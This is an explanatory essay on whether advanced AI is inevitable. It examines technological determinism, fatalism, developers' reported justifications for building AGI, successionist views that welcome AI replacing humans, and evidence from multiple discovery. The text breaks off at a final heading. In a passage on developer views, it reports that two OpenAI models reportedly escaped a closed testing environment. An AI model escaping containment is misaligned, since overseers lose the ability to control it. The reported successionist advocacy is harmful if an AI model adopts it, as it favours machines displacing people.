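# Is advanced AI inevitable? Technological determinism, the replacement of biological by digital life, and how developers justify speed

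## What does it mean to say that advanced AI is inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build such systems. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that outsiders often take talk of AGI for fantasy or marketing, while engineers at the big technology firms treat AGI as "an entirely serious goal". Some people expect the result to be succession, the passing of power and resources from humans to digital minds or to humans augmented by them.

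None of these terms has a precise definition. Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, write about AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and they decline to be more precise. This vagueness affects any claim about AGI's arrival, because two people can watch the same system at work and disagree about whether it is AGI.

Many people who build advanced AI, and some who fear it, speak as if its arrival were settled. To call a technology or an outcome inevitable is to claim that it will come about whatever particular people, firms or states choose. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, made such a claim in 1983 about the "singularity", a point at which accelerating technology transforms human life beyond recognition. He was more certain that it would come than how, and thought the process was unpredictable and "not important".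 Fisher and Severini distinguish people like Vinge, who hold that AI will inevitably transform society, from people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who hold only that it probably will. The difference matters because a probable event can fail to happen, and people may be able to make it less probable.

### Five claims in one word

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Those are two separate opinions, and a person could hold either without the other. The word "inevitable" often bundles together at least five:

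1. Advanced AI is possible.
2. Somebody will build it eventually.
3. It will arrive soon, at about the present pace, whatever anyone does.
4. Its arrival will end in the replacement of humans.
5. People should not resist it.

Each of these needs an argument of its own, because none follows from the one above it.

Some people doubt that advanced AI is even possible. Fisher and Severini cite the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn for the view that genuine intelligence may depend on biology. This is a limited objection to AGI, since the usual definitions concern what a machine can do, and a machine might do most intellectual work without having whatever Searle and McGinn think it lacks.

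Advanced AI could be possible and still never be built, unless everything possible eventually happens. The ancient logician Diodorus Cronus did believe something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* reports that he defined the possible as "that which either is or will be". Chrysippus, the Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, disagreed. His example, preserved in Cicero's *de Fato* (44 BC), was a jewel that could break although it never will. People ordinarily use "possible" as Chrysippus did. Bostrom's account of how humanity might reach a "posthuman" condition also requires more than feasibility: superintelligence must be technically feasible, and present trends in technology must continue.

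Saying that AGI will arrive eventually does not specify when. Both 2035 and 2435 count as "eventually", and confident forecasters have been wrong before. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, puts the singularity in the mid-2040s. The claim about pace also combines two assertions, that AI will advance at a certain speed and that human choices will not change that speed. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Kurzweil has argued for years with the forecaster Theodore Modis over whether progress follows an exponential curve or an S-curve that levels off. Whoever is right, a smooth curve could still result from decisions that people were free to make differently.

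Even if advanced AI arrives rapidly, it remains open who will end up in charge. The historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door. People open it by inventing the technology, then decide whether to walk through. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this comparison to AI. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the standard reply in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that technology merely opens the door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". He may be right, but this adds a premise about competition that needs its own evidence. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that people will adopt AI, not that they will lose power to it.

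Predicting an outcome is different from recommending it. Cicero observes that all men are sure to die, but nobody concludes from this that a fever should go untreated, because treatment changes when and how people die, which is most of what they care about. Someone who says that succession should not be resisted might mean that it would be good. That is an ethical opinion and does not depend on inevitability, since one can welcome succession and think it unlikely. Or they might mean that resistance is futile, which is a very old argument that does depend on inevitability.

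### Determinism and fatalism

Technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society, has a strong and a weak form. Jedlička defines the strong form as the view that technical development follows an internal logic and dictates social change, which leaves no room for choice. In the weak form, society also influences technology, so some choice remains, but technical momentum has the greater influence.

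The definition combines a thesis about where technology comes from with a thesis about what it does. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. That remark is about effects, so a reader could accept it and still think that people choose which mills to build. The claim that AGI must arrive requires the thesis about origins, and the claim that its arrival must end in succession requires the thesis about effects as well.

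Few scholars call themselves technological determinists. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, told 80,000 Hours that his teachers regarded technological determinism as a straw man. His own position is closer to the weak form. He thinks people make the decisions, but competition with rivals rewards some decisions and punishes others.

Fatalism is a different doctrine. In everyday speech, the word means resignation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually use it for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, and they argue for this view from the laws of logic or from God's foreknowledge. *Fatalism* (Craig, 1998) records a third sense, in which nothing that people choose or do makes any difference to what happens later. This last sense matches the claim that "AI is coming whatever we do".

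Craig calls fatalism "barely coherent" on the face of it. Fatalism about everything is hard to make sense of, since people's actions are themselves among the future events. But fatalism about a single event can be true. The sun, for example, will rise tomorrow whatever any government decides. Fatalism about AGI alone is therefore coherent, but it requires evidence that AGI, like the sunrise, will happen whatever people decide.

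Determinism in the general, causal sense supplies no such evidence. It is the view that earlier causes, which may include what people do, fix what happens. A causal determinist would say that a bridge had to go up given the engineers, the money and the law, whereas a fatalist would say that it would have gone up even if the engineers had stayed at home. Causal determinism could be true of every event in history without supporting fatalism. If causes fix the arrival of AGI, they include hiring, spending and legislation, and a decision to hold back would be a cause too. Strong technological determinism, by contrast, comes close to fatalism because it gives human choice no part in the result.

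### The idle argument

Greek philosophers called the reasoning that leads from fate to inaction the "idle argument." The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns a sick person deciding whether to see a doctor.

- If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
- If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
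- Either your recovery is fated or your failure to recover is.
- So it is futile to consult a doctor.

A developer can make the same argument about AGI. Either AGI will arrive or it won't. If it will, it will arrive whether or not our company holds back. If it won't, restraint is unnecessary. So restraint achieves nothing. But this reasoning counts equally against building. If AGI will come regardless, a developer who works nights to build it is wasting effort just as much as a campaigner who tries to stop it. People who call AGI inevitable and hurry to build it must therefore think that something depends on them, perhaps who builds it first or how safely it is built.

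In Cicero's account, Chrysippus replied by separating two kinds of fated event. "Socrates shall die this day" is simple, because the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius shall beget Oedipus" is compound, because Laius cannot father a son without sleeping with a woman. Chrysippus called such pairs "confatal", since fate covers both the act and the outcome. Likewise, you may be fated to recover from an illness *because* you saw the doctor, in which case the visit was not futile.

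The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply "exactly right". It adds that fatalism might still raise some other problem for the rationality of deliberation, and that philosophers have struggled to say exactly where versions of the argument without the word "fated" go wrong. One plausible diagnosis is that the mistake lies in the phrase "whether or not". If you will recover, it follows trivially that you will recover and either see a doctor or not, but it does not follow that you *would* recover if you didn't see one. Seeing a doctor is futile only if you would recover without one, and even certainty that you will recover does not establish that.

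Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought that Chrysippus had conceded too much. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power; but some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. We don't need to settle this dispute about free will to answer the question about AI. Whether or not earlier causes fix a company's decision, we can still ask whether a different decision would lead to a different outcome.

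Another of Chrysippus's examples is closer to the situation of AI developers. Suppose it is fated that Milo, the famous wrestler, will compete at Olympia. He cannot compete without an opponent, so it must also be fated that someone will wrestle him. Any one opponent could withdraw and the match would go ahead with another, but if all of them withdrew there would be no match. AGI might depend on developers in the same way, so that each could truthfully say "it will happen without me" even though it would not happen if all of them stopped.

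### Testing an inevitability claim

Chrysippus's distinction suggests a way to examine any claim of inevitability. For a given system, actor and date, one can estimate the probability that the system will exist by that date if the actor proceeds, and the probability if the actor holds back. If both are close to 100%, the system's arrival by that date is inevitable as far as that actor is concerned. Any difference between them measures the actor's influence over the outcome.

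A claim that AGI is inevitable has to include a date, because developers' choices can affect how likely AGI is by one date without affecting how likely it is by a later one. Suppose, for example, that AGI is 95% likely to exist by 2100 whether the leading developers all proceed or all hold back for a time, but that by 2030 it is 60% likely if they proceed and 30% likely if they hold back.

| When AGI arrives | Developers proceed | Developers hold back |
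|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 60% | 30% |
| After 2030, by 2100 | 35% | 65% |
| Not by 2100 | 5% | 5% |

In this world, restraint does not change the chance that AGI arrives by 2100, but it halves the chance that AGI arrives by 2030, moving 30 percentage points into the later period. The claim that "it is coming anyway" is therefore very nearly right about this century but badly wrong about this decade. If arrival in those cases slips by ten years on average, and restraint never brings it forward, the expected delay is at least three years (0.3 × 10). The test does not measure whether a three-year delay would be worth having.

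The choice of actor matters as much as the date. In the same world, a single company's withdrawal might lower the 2030 figure only from 60% to 58%, because its rivals would carry on. Milo is in this situation, where it is easy to go from saying that one company can't prevent advanced AI to saying that nobody can.

The estimates also have to account for how others respond. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a social system may push back against an effort with equal, weaker or stronger force, and sometimes amplifies it. A company's withdrawal might lead competitors to speed up or give them the confidence to slow down too, and the "holds back" figure should include both effects.

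The word "if" can mislead here, because a company's restraint can be evidence about when AGI will arrive without affecting when it arrives. A company might stop because its research had stalled, and the news that it had stopped would then be evidence that AGI was far off, even if stopping had delayed nothing. Similarly, a visit to the doctor can be a sign of a worse prognosis without making the prognosis worse, because sick people see doctors more often than healthy people do. The test therefore calls for comparing a world where the company chooses to hold back with an otherwise similar world where it does not.

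These probabilities are judgements, since nobody can run history twice, and published forecasts rarely give both of them. A forecaster who accepts the numbers in the table and thinks the developers are 90% likely to proceed would put the overall probability of AGI by 2030 at 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30%, or 57%. That single figure does not show that restraint would lower the probability by 30 percentage points, and most of her confidence depends on a guess about what the developers will choose.

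Expert surveys can leave the same gap. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini object to the sample because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and because people who answer such surveys probably already take AGI seriously. With a perfect sample, Bostrom would have learned more about what experts expect, but to learn how far the date depends on anyone's choices, he would also have had to ask them about a world in which developers hold back.

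## Which three justifications are developers said to give, and who has voiced them?

Tristan Harris was a design ethicist at Google and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology. On 27 November 2025 he gave a podcast interview to Steven Bartlett, The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). In it he quoted an unnamed friend who had interviewed "a lot of the top people at the AI companies". When this friend pressed them on why they were building AI, they fell back on three justifications:

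1. Determinism.
2. The inevitable replacement of biological life by digital life.
3. The view that this replacement is a good thing anyway.

The friend also theorized that the underlying motive is an emotional desire to meet and speak to the most intelligent entity these people have ever met, along with an "ego religious intuition" that they will somehow be part of it. In the friend's account, they find it thrilling to start a fire, and they feel they will die either way, so they would rather light it and see what happens.

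The three justifications are easier to defend together than separately. The first is that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, the second is a prediction of what will follow, and the third is that this outcome is good. Developers who lose the argument about determinism can still say that there is no reason to stop something good. They can also say that human extinction was coming regardless if they can't defend it as good.

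Harris thinks the combination also weakens a deterrent. He credits nuclear arms control to every government's fear of nuclear war. But a developer who believes that AI was always going to replace humanity might take some pride in having built the "digital God" that did it. This is Harris's own inference, which he illustrated with a hypothetical chief executive.

### How reliable is Harris's account?

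The account is second-hand. Harris did not name his friend, the people interviewed or their companies. He also did not say how many interviews there were, so it is unclear how many people his friend meant by "a lot of the tech people I talk to". No transcript of the interviews appears to be public, nor does any earlier or fuller version of the quotation.

It is also a summary, and the friend may have chosen the labels. An executive who said "if we stop, China will build it" would be making a claim about rivals, which could be true even if technology has no fixed course, but a listener might still call it "determinism". The remarks about thrill and religious feeling sound less like something an executive would say and more like the friend's interpretation.

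Bartlett told Harris that this was "the perfect description of the private conversations", and singled out the part about dying either way. This is weak as independent confirmation, because he had said earlier in the interview that he usually hears such things "one step removed", from trusted friends who have met the executives. Before Harris produced the quotation, Bartlett had also said he'd heard that executives talk about abundance in public, but in private put the risk of catastrophe well above 5% and feel caught in a race. That account supports the claim that they feel trapped, but it doesn't mention digital life replacing biological life, or the idea that this would be good.

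Harris also said he had heard that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, faced with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, said he would "clearly accelerate". Bartlett had heard almost the same thing from a friend who had spoken to the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company". Both may be describing the same conversation. If the story is accurate, it fits badly with the three justifications, because a man who decides to accelerate thinks the speed is up to him, and he is hoping for utopia.

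Harris does have contacts in the industry. In March 2026 he said on another podcast, The Great Simplification, that people inside AI labs had called him and his co-founder Aza Raskin in January 2023 to warn them that the race between companies was out of control. The callers wanted him to alert the public and the institutions in Washington, so they probably didn't think the outcome was settled. Harris and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people. The podcast's host, Nate Hagens, said that the five to seven senior AI people he had met were "wonderful people" who cared about climate and biodiversity, and Harris agreed that many in the industry have good intentions. Harris campaigns against the race, so he has a reason to repeat the most alarming things he hears, but he doesn't portray everyone in the labs as indifferent to humanity.

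### People who welcome replacement

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier described this outlook in a 2014 essay for the website Edge, eleven years before Harris's interview. He wrote of a "domineering subculture" in computing, which he considered the wealthiest and most influential in the technical world. He said it promoted a "historical determinism" in which people are inevitably making computers that will be smarter and better than us and will take over. He portrayed a typical member as saying that the takeover is good because "people had their chance". The essay contains all three justifications. Lanier was a critic of the subculture and quoted no named member, so his essay doesn't show how many people agreed. But it does make it less likely that Harris's friend imposed the pattern on a few stray remarks.

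The best-known individual case is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk disagreed with his view that people should let digital minds take over. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". The physicist Max Tegmark summarised Page's position in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), quoted in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*: digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and if we let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". Most of what the public knows about Page's views comes from other people's recollections like this one.

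If Tegmark's summary is fair, Page held the third justification and perhaps the second, but not obviously the first, since "if we let digital minds be free" implies that we might not. Musk's position is nearly the reverse. He rejected Page's view that a takeover would be good, but later founded an AI company. On The Diary Of A CEO, Bartlett and Harris recalled him posting that he had long been in something like disbelief but that the race was now on. Bartlett paraphrased this as "I have no choice but to go." Musk therefore seems to accept something close to determinism while seeing the outcome as a potential disaster.

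Others openly welcome replacement. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who used to work at Google DeepMind, has said that "we should not resist succession". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it has no preference for intelligence that runs on cells over intelligence that runs on chips. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the author David A. Price called such people the "cheerful apocalyptics" in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. He had been used to dividing the field into two other groups, optimists about controlling AI and "doomers" who wanted a time-out.

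Vox also covered a symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving, because companies had trained AI on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

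The reporter concluded that this is "not a fringe view". The symposium is poor evidence for that, because it was an invitation-only event for people interested in the idea, and attending did not imply agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Some of those who favoured radical change wanted to merge with AI or enhance the human species, which is different from wanting humans to die out.

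None of these open advocates runs OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Among the heads of those companies, Sam Altman has come closest to publicly endorsing replacement, telling MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Truthdig, that he assumes "my brain will be uploaded to the cloud". He was predicting his own survival in digital form, which resembles the hope of being "part of it" that Harris's friend described but doesn't imply that everyone else should be replaced. The evidence that current employees of these companies welcome replacement consists almost entirely of anonymous remarks.

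### Inevitability in executives' essays

Determinism is much easier to find in public. Altman described the future as "unstoppable" in 2021, and the founders of the start-up Mechanize have defended determinism in an essay. Two academics have looked for it more systematically in what executives publish. Both used critical discourse analysis, which examines how word choice, grammar and omissions present a social arrangement as natural or desirable.

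*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025. "Techno-supremacy doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's term for excessive trust in technology's superiority at solving social problems. He began with 19 executives and investors who have power over how AI is funded, built and deployed, then chose two texts from each of the seven who had written most substantially on the subject: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published nothing eligible, since interviews and short posts did not count.

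Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, counted the labels per thousand words and gave some labels double weight. For example, a 2,000-word essay with six sentences presenting technology as the driver of progress would get six points for them (three per thousand words, doubled). A text's overall score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against it. He describes the scores as a guide to closer reading, not as measures of what anyone believes.

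The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided in its favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress.

The "progress driver" label covers sentences that treat technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so those ten essays do not necessarily claim inevitability. A writer can think technology is essential to progress without thinking that any particular technology is bound to arrive. The scoring is also biased because a writer who argues that a concern about AI is mistaken earns points for the doctrine, even if the concern is mistaken.

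Pérez-Urbina's main example comes from Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Altman summarizes human history in one sentence, in which thousands of years of discovery lead people to melt sand, make computer chips and end up with systems that can create ever more capable AI. Pérez-Urbina argues that this makes AI look like the natural culmination of human effort, and that Altman's confident tone makes phrases such as "can have" read as near-certainties. The passage does suggest a culmination, but Altman calls it "one narrow way to look at human history", and "can" ordinarily expresses a possibility. Describing how people reached a point also doesn't imply that they had to reach it. Altman's use of "unstoppable" in 2021 is better evidence because it needs no interpretation.

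Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared the same essay with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which came out within weeks of it. Altman's is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand. Barkett found four shared rhetorical moves:

- Each author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies.
- Each presents AGI's arrival as the next stage of history, a move he calls "teleological naturalization".
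- Each concedes some risks within an optimistic story.
- Each makes his own company seem indispensable without presenting it as a business.

Barkett reads both authors as leaving out futures in which AI develops more slowly or under different institutions, rather than arguing against them. Because their companies are rivals with good reasons to sound different, he takes the similarity in their rhetoric as a sign that it comes from their shared position and not just from the two men's personalities.

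Two essays are a small sample for that conclusion. Barkett acknowledges that imitation, coordination or common market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. He calls the explanation that the essays are signals to investors and regulators "not wrong" but incomplete, because he thinks such essays help create the authority their authors claim. If the signalling explanation is even partly right, the essays are weaker evidence of what Altman and Amodei believe. Silence about alternatives is also hard to interpret. An essay about what powerful AI could do for medicine has to suppose that powerful AI exists, but it can do so without claiming that powerful AI is inevitable.

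The two academics disagree about Amodei's essay, which illustrates how much these findings depend on the reader. Barkett reads it as portraying AGI as historically inevitable. Pérez-Urbina classes it as "Benign Techno-Optimism", his category for texts whose utopian hopes are tempered by, among other things, passages that contradict the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. They could both be right if Amodei takes the arrival of AGI for granted but denies that good results will follow automatically. He would then be a determinist about how technology arises but not about its effects.

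Neither academic's categories include the replacement of humans, so their work bears only on the first of the three justifications.

### How common are these views?

No survey appears to have asked AI developers whether they accept any of the three. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten mentions "5-10% of people in AI development" who find replacement by AGI acceptable, but gives no source, so the figure deserves little weight.

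The journalist Jasmine Sun offers better evidence, because she spoke to developers herself and so was one step closer to them than Harris was. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in June 2026, she described long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies about AI and its effects. She found several motives for continuing to build it: optimism for humanity, techno-determinism (which Harris also found), and a wish to secure their own future in case automation creates a "permanent underclass".

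Sun called a smaller group "successionist-lite", meaning that its members either don't mind whether humans stay in control or would prefer that AIs took over. One man at a conference workshop told her that his worry about a world with AGI was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", with "monkeys" meaning humans. Another said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. She described some of these people as influential, but did not think their view was the majority view or common within the labs.

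Some of this indifference to humanity may be exaggerated. Sun also told Qureshi that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley and that provocation earns respect, with start-ups advertising that they will replace all human labour. Executives might likewise exaggerate their concern for humanity when they speak to the public.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* likewise treats the view as uncommon, and proposes an explanation for why anyone holds it. People who build something they believe could be catastrophic feel conflicted, especially those closest to the work, so they look for beliefs in which they are heroes and the future will be good. Successionism meets that need, but so do more popular beliefs, such as that it is better for the "good guys" to build AGI first, that safety work requires being close to the technology, or that the risk is not that high. This would explain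 why Harris's friend heard about digital life only after some grilling. The explanation is a conjecture about psychology, and a comforting belief could still be true.

There is firmer evidence of developers who reject at least one of the three justifications. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and says the company has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He speaks of extinction as a danger, so he evidently rejects the third justification, but he could still believe that nobody can prevent superintelligence. Suleyman challenges determinism more directly. In a 2024 essay quoted by Pérez-Urbina, he calls for technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms for "maintaining societal control of AI".

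In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and they acted after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. The signatories might still think that AGI will come eventually, but they can hardly think that its pace is fixed. They signed under their own names, and they far outnumber the documented supporters of the view that humanity should make way for machines.

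## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy. Its founders have also written the fullest recent defence of technological determinism by people who build AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, they argue, but barriers only delay the water and never keep it from the valley floor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

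1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, in an order that people discover and do not choose. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention soon follows, and several people often make the same invention independently.
3. Civilisations with no contact between them arrived at the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
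4. Attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
5. AI that replaces workers will, in the long run, outcompete AI that merely assists them.
6. Full automation will therefore come, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

The authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable", and an engineer with qualms about automating everyone's work will find the job easier to accept if they believe someone else would do it anyway. But the authors could still have good arguments for their conclusion.

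### How common is multiple discovery?

Much of the case that technology's course is fixed rests on multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly identical telephones.

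Scholars have collected cases of multiple discovery, in which people independently discover the same thing, for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton also observed that people had repeatedly and independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century. Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, credits the periodic system to at least six people.

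Merton concluded that several people normally make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises Merton's explanation as being that when a discovery has only one discoverer, others would usually have made it if he had not got there first. Merton's evidence included scientists' concern with being first, since people have little reason to hurry unless they expect a rival.

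A list of multiple discoveries can't establish how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that count both kinds of discovery. A 1966 survey asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had beaten them to a result. About 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared databank before publishing, found independent discovery in 2.9% of cases. The rate for patents looks much lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Clancy divides these by about 6.3 million successful applications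 to get a rate of 0.02%.

He then estimates how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 3% each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 2% a year, it is 67%. At either rate, a typical idea would probably go unpublished for at least two decades.

This is a bigger problem for Merton's view of typical discoveries than for determinism about AGI. The calculation treats all ideas alike, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Several well-funded companies are openly pursuing AGI, so it is unlikely that only one of them could ever reach it. The counts also miss people who would have made a discovery later but stopped looking when they heard that someone else had made it.

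Wars partly get around that last difficulty, because they keep scientists from hearing about each other's work. When the First World War began, the share of citations going to scientists on the other side fell by 85%. According to research Clancy describes, the two sides' papers then grew less similar in subject with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

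If the technology tree dictated what people discover next, isolated groups should have made the same discoveries in parallel. A determinist could reply that pure mathematics is under little commercial or military pressure, so its course can vary more than that of jet engine design. That reply is reasonable, but it attributes the course of discovery to those pressures rather than to the technology tree.

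### From one inventor to all of them

Even if Merton was right, at least about important inventions, someone would still have to make them. Any one inventor could be replaced, just as Milo could wrestle a different opponent, but the invention would not happen if there were no inventors at all.

If five teams are trying to make the same invention, and each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding by a certain year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Without one of the teams, it is still 94%. But if a new law or a loss of funding cuts every team's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 41%. In this example, removing one team makes little difference, but a decision that affects all of them more than halves the chance of the invention.

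Simultaneous inventors often depend on the same conditions. Hall and Héroult both needed a great deal of electricity, which dynamos had recently made cheap. Whittle and von Ohain both lived in countries that were rearming. Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, but the British Air Ministry declined to pay for its development, and he did not run an engine until 1937. Materials improved in those seven years, so money was not the only obstacle, but with more money he would probably have run one sooner.

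Barnett and colleagues give a more recent example. They infer from the revenue of the chip-maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the invention came only two years after its prerequisite. But this computing power existed because people had paid for it, and OpenAI had to raise a lot of money to use it. We therefore can't infer from this example how long the gap would have been without heavy investment.

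Luke Drago makes a similar point in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago uses the word for the belief that technological development is likewise preordained, so nobody is to blame for speeding it up. He points out that Google chose to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors did not expect a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, since somebody else might have supplied the money or the idea a few years later, but even a difference of a few years would mean that people's choices affected the date.

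### What the technology tree leaves open

Dependencies between inventions only partly determine the order in which they appear. If a society needs A before it can build either B or C, A must come first, but B and C can come in either order. If ten inventions all depend on A and not on one another, they can appear in 10! different orders, or about 3.6 million. Drago's example is that "you do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields", and he sees no reason in principle why tools for cyberattack must come before tools for defence. He and others call the deliberate attempt to develop protective technologies first "differential technological development".

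The tree also doesn't determine when a technology appears. Drago says that the ancient Greeks built a primitive analogue computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. He also cites Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two millennia. People had already made both, so the prerequisites had existed.

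Barnett and colleagues' best evidence for a fixed course comes from the meeting of the Spanish and the Aztecs in 1519. Their societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities on grid plans, currency, monumental buildings, bureaucracies and standing armies. That would be odd if technology could develop in any direction. But the timing varied widely. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica, and the Spanish had ocean-going ships, guns and steel swords when the Aztecs had none of them. If separate societies can reach the same technology thousands of years apart, convergence supports the claim that AGI will come eventually, but not that it must come this century.

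There are also few independent cases. People wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China, but Egypt and Mesopotamia traded with each other, so one may have got the idea from the other.

Drago also disputes one of the technologies on their list, the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one over 60 miles long, yet neither the Maya nor the Aztecs used wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago is not convinced, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He doesn't show that carts would have been worth using on mountain paths, so the usual explanation may still be right. Even so, the case shows that a society can invent a technology without adopting it for a major use. That matters here because Mechanize is predicting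 what people will use AI for.

Drago argues that determinists cannot defend their view by pointing to the cars in Mexico today, because a theory that every technology will arrive, however long it takes, is unfalsifiable. He adds that the spread of an invention is different from its independent discovery. The Aztecs' descendants got the cart from the Spanish rather than inventing it themselves.

Designs can also vary. Barnett and colleagues point out that vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, evolved camera-like eyes separately. But in vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it. In octopuses they run behind the retina, so there is no blind spot. A similar difference in design would matter a great deal if two AI systems could do the same work but only one reliably followed instructions.

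### Does competition fix the course?

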